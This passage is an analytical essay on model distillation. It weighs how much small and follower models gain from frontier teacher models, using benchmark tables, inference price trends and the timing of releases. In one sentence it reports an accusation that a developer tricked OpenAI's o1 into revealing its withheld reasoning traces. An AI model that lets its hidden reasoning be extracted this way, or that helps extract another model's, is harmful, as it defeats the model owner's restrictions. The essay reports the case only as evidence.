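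Another problem is that extra tokens make little difference once a model has trained on trillions of them. By the Chinchilla formula, increasing the training text of a 32-billion-parameter model from 6 trillion to 36 trillion tokens lowers its loss by only about 2%. This is a rough calculation outside the range of the original experiments, but it means a small shortfall in capability can correspond to a large difference in tokens. Olmo 3 could therefore be only slightly behind Qwen 3 overall without using its training tokens anywhere near six times as efficiently.

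The sixfold figure is good evidence that a developer with a modest budget and mostly open-weight teachers can get close to a much more expensive model, but it doesn't put an upper limit on how much those teachers contributed.

### Why comparisons between models mislead

Ettinger and colleagues ran the same tests on many base models, so differences in test settings don't affect the comparison. They did not test Comma. The table orders four small models by how much their training used other models. The scores are for base models, so the post-training column applies only to the finished versions.

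| Model | Training tokens | Role of other models in the base model | Role in post-training | Maths | Code | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma 7B | 1 or 2 trillion | Helped filter web pages and code | No post-training | – | – | – |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4 trillion | Wrote maths text | Wrote and ranked answers | 41.7 | 10.4 | 64.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 6 trillion | Wrote over half of the midtraining text | Wrote reasoning and answers, graded attempts | 54.7 | 30.7 | 66.4 |
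| Qwen 3 8B | 36 trillion | Wrote synthetic text | Supplied answers and probabilities | 67.2 | 46.1 | 78.8 |

The models that relied more on teachers score higher, but they also trained on more tokens. Qwen 3 8B trained on six times as many tokens as Olmo 3 7B and is slightly larger, so it should do better even if neither had a teacher.

More tokens don't guarantee a better model, though. The 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus, a Swiss model, trained on 15 trillion tokens but scored only 29.2 in maths and 19.0 in code. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a model designed to be legally compliant and to serve languages around the world, whereas Ai2 kept only English web pages for Olmo 3. English-language tests don't measure what Apertus learned in other languages.

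Results for larger models show how much developers' priorities matter. The next table adds tests that Ai2 did not use while developing Olmo 3. The compute figures are estimates from the usual rule of thumb, and the Qwen 2.5 figure assumes 18 trillion training tokens.

| Model | Compute (FLOP) | Maths | Maths, new test | Code | Code, new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 39.7 | 20.1 | 23.3 | 8.1 |
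| K2-V2 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 72.9 | 29.8 | 38.4 | 19.9 |
| Marin 32B | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 49.3 | 26.7 | 30.8 | 17.3 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 53.9 | 22.0 | 20.5 | 8.2 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 61.9 | 29.6 | 39.7 | 21.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 64.7 | 40.7 | 48.3 | 40.3 |

Apertus 70B and K2-V2, a fully open model from the LLM360 project, are the same size and were trained on the same number of tokens, but K2-V2 scores 33 points higher in maths. After about 12 trillion tokens, the gap was only 12 points. Most of the gap appeared in the last stages of training, when developers often add worked solutions and instructions. Teacher models may well have contributed, but differences in languages, the share of maths and code, and the skill and aims of the two teams may have too.

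Tuning to benchmarks also distorts the comparison. Olmo 3 is 3 points behind Qwen 2.5 on the maths tests that Ai2 used during development, but 11 points behind on the new one. On code tests, the gap grows from 9 points to 18. The tests differ in difficulty, so these gaps aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that Ai2's data helped most on the tests it used during development.

Some of that data closely followed particular benchmarks. To improve on MATH, Ettinger and colleagues had a model write 100 similar problems for each of the 7,500 problems in the benchmark's training set. In RL, they used instructions based partly on the training version of IFBench, the test on which Olmo has its largest lead over Qwen 3. This is legitimate, and they removed training text that matched the test questions. They also checked for leaks by running RL with random rewards, which did not improve the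 scores. Still, such material can raise a benchmark score much more than general capability. According to Interconnects, Chinese developers' approach to benchmarks also makes them appear closer to the frontier than they are.

Licences restrict developers' choice of teacher models as well as human-written text. Ai2 had good results with SwallowMath, a collection of web pages rewritten by Llama models, but its licence was too restrictive. Ai2 rewrote the same kind of pages with Qwen 3 and got a slightly larger gain on MATH, 18.5 points compared with 16.0, though with more tokens. A replacement for a similar collection of code worked less well, raising scores on the programming test HumanEval by 5.0 points, compared with 10.3 for the original. Changing teachers can therefore greatly reduce the gain on one task without reducing it on another.

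### Which pairs come nearest to a fair test?

Olmo 3 and its predecessor make one of the better pairs, because the same organisation trained both at the same size and on similar amounts of text. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the earlier model, which already used synthetic maths but far fewer reasoning traces. Ai2 also published scores from before midtraining, when hardly any teacher-written text had entered either model on purpose:

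| 32-billion-parameter model | Maths before midtraining | Maths after | Code before midtraining | Code after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 33.2 | 53.9 | 16.0 | 20.5 |
| Olmo 3 | 48.4 | 69.7 | 29.8 | 39.7 |

Olmo 3 led OLMo 2 by 15 points in maths and 14 in code before midtraining, and by 16 and 19 points afterwards. Most of its advantage therefore came from better pretraining, including more text about science, maths and programming, rather than from the extra teacher-written material. The quality filter may have been influenced by chatbots, and scores taken partway through training also depend on the training schedule. Still, this is evidence that a developer can make substantial progress mainly by choosing human-written text more carefully.

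Both models improved a lot during midtraining, but we can't credit all of the improvement to teachers. Ai2 also added better web pages and code at this stage and gradually lowered the learning rate, which normally improves a model whatever text it is trained on.

An ablation in the Olmo 3 project isolates part of the teacher models' contribution. Ettinger and colleagues compared midtraining with and without reasoning traces and instruction data, using 100 billion tokens in both runs. Including this material raised the maths score from 43.1 to 48.7, the code score from 23.3 to 24.4 and the average from 48.8 to 50.7. However, the run without it still contained other model-written text, so the comparison understates the effect of removing all such text. The gains also come from examples of reasoning and instructions in general, which people could have written at greater expense.

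A smaller test covered only reasoning data that Ai2 had generated with GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Adding this data to a 5-billion-token run raised accuracy on GSM8K from 18.4% to 26.8% and on HumanEval from 7.9% to 19.5%, but lowered it on MMLU from 55.2% to 53.7%. The comparison run used only web pages, so human-written maths and code might have produced some of the same gains.

Olmo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B are a less useful pair for judging the effect of teachers, because Olmo's base model already trailed Qwen's by 10 to 17 points in each of MMLU's four subject groups, before Alibaba's distillation in post-training. The finished Olmo model scores 77.8% on MMLU and the Qwen model 85.4%, a gap that Ettinger and colleagues attribute mainly to distillation from Alibaba's largest model. Alibaba's much larger training set is at least as plausible an explanation, perhaps together with synthetic text in pretraining.

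A cleaner test would be fairly cheap. Ai2 has released its intermediate models, data and code, so researchers could take Olmo 3 7B from before midtraining and repeat that stage with human-written solutions in place of all model-written text. At the training speed Ai2 reports, 100 billion tokens would take about 3,600 chip-hours, or roughly $7,000 at $2 per chip-hour. The same run on the 32-billion-parameter model would cost about $28,000. Both figures exclude the cost of finding or commissioning the solutions. Researchers could then apply the same RL to the original and new versions, and train the new one for longer to see how much extra compute it needs to match the original.

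## Does distillation explain the fall in inference prices?

Customers notice the falling cost of AI mainly as a lower price for running finished models, which developers call inference. That price can fall even when training gets no cheaper, for instance when a developer trains a small model for longer. Four things determine the price of an answer:

price = tokens in the answer × operations per token × cost per operation × markup

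Smaller models and sparse ones, such as mixture-of-experts models, need fewer operations per token. Cheaper chips lower the cost of each operation, as does software that keeps the chips busier. Competition reduces providers' markup. A teacher model can help a developer reach a given score with a smaller model.

### What a fixed score costs to run

Epoch AI estimated that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40× a year. For other tests and scores, its estimates ranged from 9× to 900×. These estimates use prices per token, so they overstate the fall if newer models write longer answers.

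Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, avoided this problem by pricing whole tests. They took the number of tokens each model used on a test and multiplied it by the lowest price any provider charged, which they found in archived copies of Artificial Analysis's website. The prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. For GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, they had 138 prices for 93 models. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, they had only 21 prices for 19 models. They then fitted the formula:

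ln(price of the test) = a + b × ln(score / (1 − score)) + c × (years elapsed)

The constant c gives the yearly change in price at a fixed score. The fit excludes every model that cost more and scored lower than an earlier one. The table shows how many times cheaper a given score became each year, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Test | All models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× (2.4–11.5×) | 4.6× (2.2–9.6×) |
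| Mock AIME problems | 11.7× (5.3–25.9×) | 4.7× (1.9–11.3×) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× (0.7–32.2×) | Too few models |

Gundlach and colleagues put the fall at 5× to 10× a year for "frontier models", meaning those with the best price for their score. The most capable models instead became 3 to 18 times more expensive to run each year, because they were larger and wrote longer answers.

The result depends heavily on which models Gundlach and colleagues dropped. With every open-weight model included, the price of a given GPQA score fell only 1.2× a year, with an interval from 0.6× to 2.4×. They suggest that many developers were aiming for other things, such as speed. But their rule for dropping models also makes the fall steeper. It removes a poor-value model only if a better one already existed, so poor-value models from early in the period stay in while later ones drop out. The 4.6× figure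 applies to a buyer who always looks for the best deal.

### From 5× to 3×

Anyone can run an open-weight model, so companies that sell access to one can't charge much more than the computation costs them. Gundlach and colleagues therefore use the price trend for open-weight models to remove the effect of competition. Dividing the overall GPQA trend (5.3× a year) by the open-weight trend (4.6×) suggests that shrinking markups lowered prices by a factor of about 1.15 a year on GPQA, compared with 2.5 on the AIME problems.

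They then adjust for cheaper chips, using Epoch AI's estimate of 30% a year. They treat this as a 30% fall in cost, so their figure for GPQA Diamond is 4.60 × 0.7 = 3.22× a year, with a 90% interval from 1.54× to 6.75×. However, Epoch AI's estimate is for a 30% rise in performance per dollar, which lowers costs by only 23%. Dividing 4.60 by 1.3 gives 3.5×, a small difference compared with the interval. Tadepalli also uses the 3.22× figure, but warns that it comes from a small set of open models over a short period.

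Gundlach and colleagues call the remaining 3× a year algorithmic progress, which they define to include better training data, sparse models and distillation. The 3× therefore includes any contribution from teacher models, along with gains from better serving software.

Other price data show a similar rate of decline but give less clear evidence about markups. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses weekly sales data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to many developers' models. Quality-adjusted prices fell about 70% a year, or by a factor of 3.3. Developers rarely cut the price of an existing model, so the fall came from new models that offered more for the money.

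A new model can still be cheaper because its developer charges a lower markup. DeepSeek-R1 launched at $0.55 per million tokens, compared with $15 for OpenAI's o1, and *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) attributes OpenAI's higher price to market power rather than cost. It also finds that cheaper chips contributed almost nothing to the fall in token prices.

### Byrnes's explanation

Byrnes proposes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that distillation is the main reason for the 3×. As the largest models improve, developers distil them into better small models, which reach scores that used to require a bigger model. Byrnes gives an example with invented sizes in a reply to a comment. A 100-billion-parameter model distilled from one version of Anthropic's Claude Opus might score the same as a 40-billion-parameter model distilled from a later, better version, so the operations per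 token would fall by a factor of 2.5. Byrnes wrote the post quickly, does not claim to be an expert and offers no measurements to support this proposal.

The commenter had objected that distillation improves small models only once, when developers start using it, and that small models then improve only as fast as large ones do. Byrnes's example partly answers this objection, since a better teacher can keep improving students of a fixed size. But it doesn't show what would have happened without distillation. If the data behind the later Opus would also have let a developer without a teacher shrink its model 2.5×, distillation would be a constant saving and wouldn't make prices fall any faster.

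Distillation therefore explains falling prices only if it gives small models something they couldn't have learned directly from the same data, such as skills the teacher has because of its size. If Byrnes is right, small models should improve when their teachers get larger and better, and small models without teachers should improve more slowly.

Byrnes mainly has in mind companies that distil their own large models into "mini" versions. Even if this explains the fall in prices, cheap models don't necessarily depend on a competitor's frontier model.

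### Capability per parameter

In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) measured how much capability developers fit into a model of a given size. They trained a series of small reference models and estimated how scores rise with the number of parameters. A model's density is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its score, divided by the model's own parameter count. A 4-billion-parameter model that performs like a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

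Across 29 open-weight base models, the highest density doubled about every 95 days from February 2023, or about 14× a year. *Small models, big threats* (2026) reports a similar trend among more than 5,000 models on a public leaderboard, where the model size needed to reach one particular score fell about tenfold in a year. It also warns that developers may have tuned some of these models to the benchmarks.

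Density was rising quickly even before developers could train on ChatGPT's answers. On MMLU, Xiao and colleagues estimate that it grew about 5.8× a year before ChatGPT's release and 14× a year afterwards (0.0048 and 0.0073 a day on a log scale). If progress without teachers had continued at the old rate, teachers could explain at most about a third of the later log-scale rate. This limit is rough because the earlier trend is based on few models and might have slowed. Xiao and colleagues attribute the acceleration to more investment and better open-weight models, and the overall rise mainly to more and better pretraining data.

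However, small models have not become better at storing facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked models 1,400 questions, many about obscure facts such as the year an institution was founded. Across 100 open-weight models, newer ones scored no higher than older ones of the same size, within the margin of error. Earlier research suggests that a parameter can store about two to four bits of factual knowledge. A better teacher can't remove that limit, so distillation more plausibly explains cheaper reasoning than cheaper knowledge, and GPQA questions require both.

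### Small models distilled from larger ones

*Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mistral, a French AI company, made three small models from its 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.1. Mistral removed the less important parts of the large model, trained what remained to match the original's output probabilities, and repeated the process to make each smaller model. The scores below are for base models.

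| Model | MATH | GPQA Diamond | MMLU | TriviaQA (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24-billion-parameter teacher | 55.8% | 36.9% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| 14-billion student | 67.6% | 39.9% | 79.4% | 74.9% |
| 8-billion | 62.6% | 39.9% | 76.1% | 68.1% |
| 3-billion | 60.1% | 33.8% | 70.7% | 59.2% |

The 8-billion-parameter student matched its teacher on GPQA with a third of the parameters but scored 11 points lower on TriviaQA, which fits Li's finding about facts. All three students beat the teacher at maths, so they must have gained some skill from new training data or from a post-trained version of the teacher. Mistral found that using a post-trained teacher helped with maths and code.

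Mistral didn't train the same models without a teacher, so the nearest comparison is Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B. It scored 79.4% on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model scored 79.3%. Mistral's models needed 1 to 3 trillion training tokens and Qwen 3 needed 36 trillion, but models of the same size cost about the same to run. Mistral's method therefore reduced the training needed without making this level of performance cheaper to run. Qwen 3's training text included synthetic data, so the comparison doesn't show what a developer could do with no teacher.

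The evidence that better teachers make better small models is mixed. When Mistral replaced the 24-billion-parameter teacher with the much stronger Mistral Medium 3, the student did worse after pretraining, which agrees with the earlier experiments on teacher strength. The stronger teacher helped in post-training, so Byrnes's explanation is more convincing for skills that models learn at that stage. Researchers could test it directly by distilling old and new versions of a large model into students of the same size, and also training such students on each year's data without a teacher.

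Xiao and colleagues compared several small models with the larger models that developers had pruned or distilled to make them. Only one, Google's Gemma 2 9B, was denser than its parent. The others lost more capability than their smaller size would predict, possibly because their developers didn't train them for long enough. Such a model can still be denser than last year's models, but only because its parent was already dense. In these cases, distillation passed on some of the progress in large models without adding to it.

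### Other ways to make a model cheaper to run

Longer training can let a much smaller model match a larger one without a teacher. Meta trained its largest original Llama model, with 65 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and later trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion. By the Chinchilla formula, a model with about 9.5 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would reach the same loss as the 65-billion-parameter model. It would need about a seventh as many operations per token and about 1.6× as much training compute. Training on 36 trillion tokens, the amount used for Qwen 3 a year later, would reduce the size needed by only another 1.4×. This calculation goes beyond the range of the Chinchilla experiments, but it suggests that longer training explains more of the fall in prices before 2024 than of the fall during the period Gundlach and colleagues studied.

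Sparse models became much more common during that period. DeepSeek-R1, for example, uses only an eighteenth of its parameters for each token. The saving at a fixed score is less than eighteenfold, because a dense model could match R1 with fewer total parameters. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, sparse models offered the best value at many of the higher scores, while dense open-weight models stopped improving at about 60% on GPQA Diamond. The sparse models were often newer, so their design may not be the only reason. Li found that a sparse model's knowledge depends more on its total parameters than on the number it uses for each token. A sparse model can therefore store more knowledge than a small dense one that needs about as much compute, though it takes more memory.

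Sparsity can also work inside a network's individual layers. In *Sparsing Law*, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a 2.4-billion-parameter model in which about 94% of the internal signals were inactive for any token. It ran 4.1× faster than its dense version.

Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer bits, which saves memory and usually speeds up the model. According to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, Google's Gemma 4 26B A4B takes about 14 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, instead of roughly 52 at the usual 16. Byrnes points out that a parameter can't take less than one bit, so developers can't repeat this saving for long. Quantisation can also lower a model's quality, which a price comparison may miss. Li cites a test in which 11 of 31 services selling access to Llama models gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's originals. If the cheapest provider runs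 a slightly worse version, the data pairs its price with too high a score.

Serving software matters as well. Between December 2022 and August 2024, the price of a million tokens from a model at least as good as GPT-3.5 fell 267×, from $20 to $0.075. At 95 days per doubling, density would have risen about 84× in that time. If price is proportional to model size, the remaining drop of about 3× would come from software, chips and markups.

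RL can raise a small model's score without a teacher. In DeepSeek's experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model, RL alone produced a little under half the GPQA improvement that training on R1's outputs did. Both methods make answers longer, which offsets some of the saving from using a smaller model. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had one teacher answer the same questions with and without written reasoning, then trained students of five sizes on each set of answers. The reasoning answers were 5 to 20 times longer. At equal compute, students trained on the short answers matched or nearly matched any others in most cases. Learning to reason from a teacher can therefore raise a small model's score without making that score cheaper to reach.

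### How much remains undetermined

The table divides the 5.3× yearly fall in price on GPQA Diamond among possible causes. The first two rows come from Gundlach and colleagues' figures. The third uses the rough calculation for longer training, and the fourth assumes that sparse designs doubled efficiency once over the 19 months of data.

| Cause | Yearly factor | Share of the fall on a log scale |
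|---|---|---|
| Thinner markups | 1.15× | 9% |
| Cheaper chips | 1.43× | 21% |
| Longer training (illustration) | 1.4× | 19% |
| Sparse models (assumption) | 1.5× | 26% |
| Undetermined | 1.5× | 25% |

The last row combines the effects of distillation, quantisation, serving software, RL and better human-written data. If neither longer training nor sparse models helped, contrary to the two illustrative rows, the undetermined share rises to 70%. If sparse models saved more than assumed, it could fall to zero. For the AIME problems, where markups seem to have shrunk faster, the same method leaves at most 48% undetermined.

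The rows may also overlap. Some of the extra text used for longer training is synthetic, so teachers may account for part of that row. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, face a similar problem with training costs. They found that, among major developers, the training compute needed to reach one particular score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell 50-fold. They give equal credit to methods shared across the industry and to each company's own techniques, and suspect that both also lower inference prices. They list teacher models among the companies' own techniques, but if most companies use teachers, much of the benefit would count as shared progress.

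## What would followers lose if frontier teachers were closed to them?

Followers would probably lose a several-fold saving in compute at first, then recover part of it as they found other teachers. Nobody has measured the loss, but it may soon become visible because Anthropic and OpenAI both announced new defences against distillation in autumn 2026. For now, the best evidence comes from how followers with little compute keep up and whether their models improve when a new teacher appears.

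### Keeping up with a tenth of the compute

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI considers three ways for companies with far less compute to stay close to the frontier: inventing better methods, copying other companies' methods, and using the outputs of frontier models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps followers more than leaders.

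Epoch AI doubts that followers can out-invent the leaders, who can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Scaling laws and reasoning models both came from companies with plenty of compute. However, a shortage of chips does encourage risky ideas that save compute, and DeepSeek has produced several.

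Copying can be quick. A small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with little public information. Several companies had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. However, leaders copy too, especially from followers who publish their work. Even a follower who learned a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying evidently hasn't spared them the research.

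Epoch AI thinks the outputs of frontier models help followers most. It guesses, with low confidence, that they shrink a tenfold compute gap several times over but don't close it. If the saving were 5×, for example, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would perform as if it had half. Its evidence includes DeepSeek's distilled student models and Olmo 3's sixfold saving in training tokens, but neither isolates the effect of a teacher.

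The other evidence comes from OpenAI's "mini" models. They run so fast that they plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. This is weak evidence about outside followers, because small models mainly reduce running costs and OpenAI has full access to its own teachers. The mini models also do worse on questions that require a lot of knowledge.

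Followers seem able to get enough data. Anthropic alleges that MiniMax had more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. Epoch AI converts this to roughly 100 billion tokens, compared with about 4 billion for distilling R1. Interconnects assumes longer exchanges and estimates 150 to 400 billion tokens for MiniMax and Moonshot together. SCSP's think-tank report *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) cites a later allegation by Anthropic that operators affiliated with Alibaba had over 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026. At the 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange that Interconnects uses, that would be 290 to 720 billion tokens. None of these figures shows how much of the text a developer trained on, or how much it helped.

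We can convert a saving in compute into a delay:

delay in years = log(saving lost) / log(yearly fall in compute)

If the compute needed for a capability falls 10× a year, a follower with a fixed budget who loses a 5× saving has to wait about eight months for the capability to come back within budget. If it falls 3× a year, the wait is almost 18 months. In the 10× case, the wait drops to under six months if the follower's budget also triples every year. These illustrative figures assume that the follower finds no substitute and that the compute requirement keeps falling at the same rate without the teacher.

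### Dating a teacher's effect

If followers depend on a particular teacher, their models should improve after it becomes available and improve more slowly after its owner withdraws it or hides its reasoning. The improvement must also come late enough for followers to have collected the teacher's answers, selected the useful ones and trained on them.

Followers can start collecting a new frontier model's answers almost as soon as it is released. According to SCSP, MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. MiniMax apparently expected the new model to be a better teacher than the old one, though we don't know whether its own models improved as a result.

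Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out 49 days after Claude Opus 4.8, 37 days after Claude Fable 5 and 7 days after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Lambert concludes that Fable 5 probably had no effect as a teacher on Kimi K3 or on Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 still scored 158 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, against 163 for Fable 5, according to SCSP. Moonshot therefore probably got close to the frontier without learning much, if anything, from Fable 5.

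Kimi K3 may still have learned from older Claude models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot of conducting more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude aimed at skills such as coding and using software tools. K3 launched five months later, which left enough time to train it on the answers. The timing therefore rules out one model as a teacher, but it doesn't show that Moonshot could have built K3 without any teacher.

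Moonshot's next model gives the opposite result. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, about five months after Fable 5 came out, so Fable 5 could have taught it. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the best closed models at release, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. Moonshot caught up a little after a stronger teacher became available, as the dependence theory predicts. But a one-month change between two releases could easily have other causes, and the dates don't show whether Moonshot used Fable 5 as a teacher.

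OpenAI's o1 is the clearest case of a company hiding a teacher's reasoning. OpenAI withheld the reasoning traces when it launched o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 about four months later. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of tricking the model into revealing its traces. Either DeepSeek got the traces despite the restriction, or it caught up without them, which is plausible because its reinforcement learning also worked on a base model that predates o1. Either way, this case doesn't suggest that hiding traces delays followers for long.

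Google initially showed users Gemini's reasoning traces but later hid them too. Epoch AI mentions an analysis of the words different models overuse, which suggests that DeepSeek had switched from OpenAI's outputs to Gemini's. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this kind of evidence. If the analysis is right, a follower that loses one teacher can move to another, and a restriction by a single company would have little visible effect.

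SCSP's readings of Epoch AI's index show no clear pattern around these events. The best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by about 26 points in September 2023, about 3 points in January 2025 and about 9 points in November 2025. Kimi K3 then came within 5 points of Fable 5. SCSP cautions that the data cannot separate Chinese developers' own progress from gains due to distillation.

A sharper test would look for improvements in whatever the teacher is unusually good at. In February 2026, Interconnects rated Claude Opus 4.6 above every rival at working through long tasks on its own, and predicted that this advantage would fade within months. If MiniMax had improved at those tasks and not at maths, where good teachers were already common, Claude would be a likely cause. Most developers were trying to improve at such tasks at the time, though, so the test would also need a similar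 developer without access to Claude for comparison.

### Why a steady lag is ambiguous

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones. An open-weight model's lag is the time from the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score to the day its weights became public. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale.

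| Model | Developer | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 days |

These lags run from about two to six months. They may understate the real gap, because companies can reach a score with a private model long before they release one. Amazon's lag is the longest in the table even though American export controls don't limit its supply of chips, so the lag must also depend on a developer's skill, priorities and when it entered the field.

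If followers depended on frontier teachers, we would expect them to trail the frontier by a fairly steady interval. Suppose a follower takes two months to collect and filter a new model's answers and three months to train on them. It will stay about five months behind, however fast the frontier moves.

But a follower that never uses the leader's models can also have a steady lag. Suppose more chips and better methods make both the leader and the follower 30× more effective every year, and the follower has a tenth of the leader's compute. The follower then reaches each capability log 10 / log 30 years, or about eight months, after the leader. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The 30× is invented, but Epoch AI's weak guess is that the capability gap has stayed about the same because the overall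 compute gap has.

The lag may be shrinking. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agents that carry out long tasks. At the start of each era, a leading company pulls ahead with a new kind of model, and others then work out how it was done. Cloutier and colleagues ran a different set of benchmarks for each era and found that open-weight models caught up with the first closed model in half the time it had taken in the previous era.

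Their measure counts the lag from the first closed model of an era, while Raschka counts it from the first closed model with the same score, which may be a much later one. By Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind a model from May 2024. By theirs, it was 16 months behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

Better access to teachers could explain why followers are catching up faster, and Cloutier and colleagues mention distillation as one reason that methods don't stay secret. But followers have also gained experience, money and access to published recipes. Three eras are too few to separate these causes, and the choice of models and benchmarks for each era was partly a matter of judgement.

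### If the frontier slowed down

If the leaders slowed down, a follower that did not depend on frontier teachers would keep going and close the gap, while a dependent one would eventually run out of better teachers. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (December 2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that this difference matters more than the current gap. They consider a case in which American companies slow down to allow more time for safety work but cannot reach an agreement with China.

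They divide Chinese models' capabilities into those that Chinese developers achieve with domestic chips, talent and data, and those that derive from the United States. The second group includes capabilities gained through smuggled chips, espionage, purchased training tasks and distillation. They single out distillation because its influence is "plausibly significant" and because they think American companies could do a lot to prevent it.

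*America First* (2026) notes an apparent conflict between two claims that the same people sometimes make: that China might overtake the United States if American companies slow down, and that Chinese progress has come from copying American models. If Chinese developers depend on American models, slower American development should slow them too.

Followers could keep learning from a frontier model that had stopped improving until they had absorbed most of what it could teach. If frontier progress slowed but access stayed open, a follower that depends on frontier teachers would therefore probably catch up before it slowed down. Closing access as well would slow it sooner.

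How much longer a follower would take to catch up without teachers depends on whether teachers lower its costs or make them fall faster. Suppose a follower is seven months behind when the frontier stops advancing and all access to teachers ends. If its progress didn't depend on teachers, it would catch up in seven months. If newer teachers had provided half of its yearly progress, it would move at half speed and need 14 months. If they had provided three-quarters, it would need 28 months.

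If teachers had instead given the follower a constant 5× saving without affecting its yearly progress of 10×, it would need about eight months to make up for the lost saving and another seven to catch up, or 15 months in all. These examples use invented effects, and a real follower would find substitutes during that time.

祁 (2026) describes how the leaders could also speed up while closing access, in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, a Chinese commentary on why American models have pulled ahead again. In the past, a better American model was potentially a better teacher for everyone. If American companies now keep a better model's reasoning to themselves and use the model in their own research, the improvement helps only them. 祁 thinks this could turn a stable gap into a growing one, but says there is not yet enough evidence that it has.

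### What could replace a closed teacher

The case that followers would recover quickly rests on how they use a teacher's answers. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* argues that the answers mostly get a student started before RL, and that a lack of early successes rarely holds RL back. Developers have more trouble building varied tasks, grading attempts reliably and preventing the model from cheating. They have to solve these problems themselves even with a teacher.

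The newsletter Interconnected (a different publication from Interconnects) makes a similar prediction. Its author visited most of the leading Chinese developers in 2026 and came to see distillation as a quick fix for a shortage of good data. On this view, losing access would be a temporary setback, and it would hurt independent companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax most, because developers inside large technology companies can use data from other parts of the business.

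Anthropic's allegation about Alibaba makes that distinction less convincing. Interconnected pointed out that Anthropic had not accused any of the large technology companies, but Anthropic later attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba-affiliated operators, more than it had attributed to the three independent companies combined. If the allegation is correct, a company with plenty of its own data still thought Claude's answers were worth obtaining.

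Paid experts are another possible substitute. Western developers buy experts' written solutions from data companies, but China has no comparable industry, according to Interconnected. One Chinese team told Interconnected's author that it had tried local suppliers and found the quality poor. Interconnected expects suppliers to appear if there is enough demand, since the business is easy to enter.

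But people are much more expensive than models. At a hypothetical but modest price of $50 per solution, experts would charge $40 million to write 800,000 solutions. DeepSeek could generate that many with R1 for around $10,000. A well-funded developer could pay the experts without using any more chips, so losing a teacher might increase its spending on data but not its training compute.

Open-weight teachers are the cheapest alternative. Lambert argues that they are now strong enough to remove the need for access to Claude or GPT, and may be easier to learn from because developers can modify them. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax obtained 100 billion tokens. Generating that many with a model of R1's design would take about 7.4 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 0.2% of the estimated compute for training R1. But the developer must own or rent chips to do this, whereas a customer of a closed model needs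 none. According to Interconnects, this is a major attraction of closed models for Chinese companies, which often have more money than they can spend on chips.

By Raschka's figures, the best open-weight teacher has usually been two to six months behind the best closed one. Losing that much quality would hardly matter to a developer trying to match a model from last year. It would matter more to Moonshot, which has no better open teacher to turn to because its Kimi K3.1 Pro already leads the open-weight models. If the leading open-weight developers slowed down, everyone who uses their models as substitutes for closed ones would eventually slow down too.

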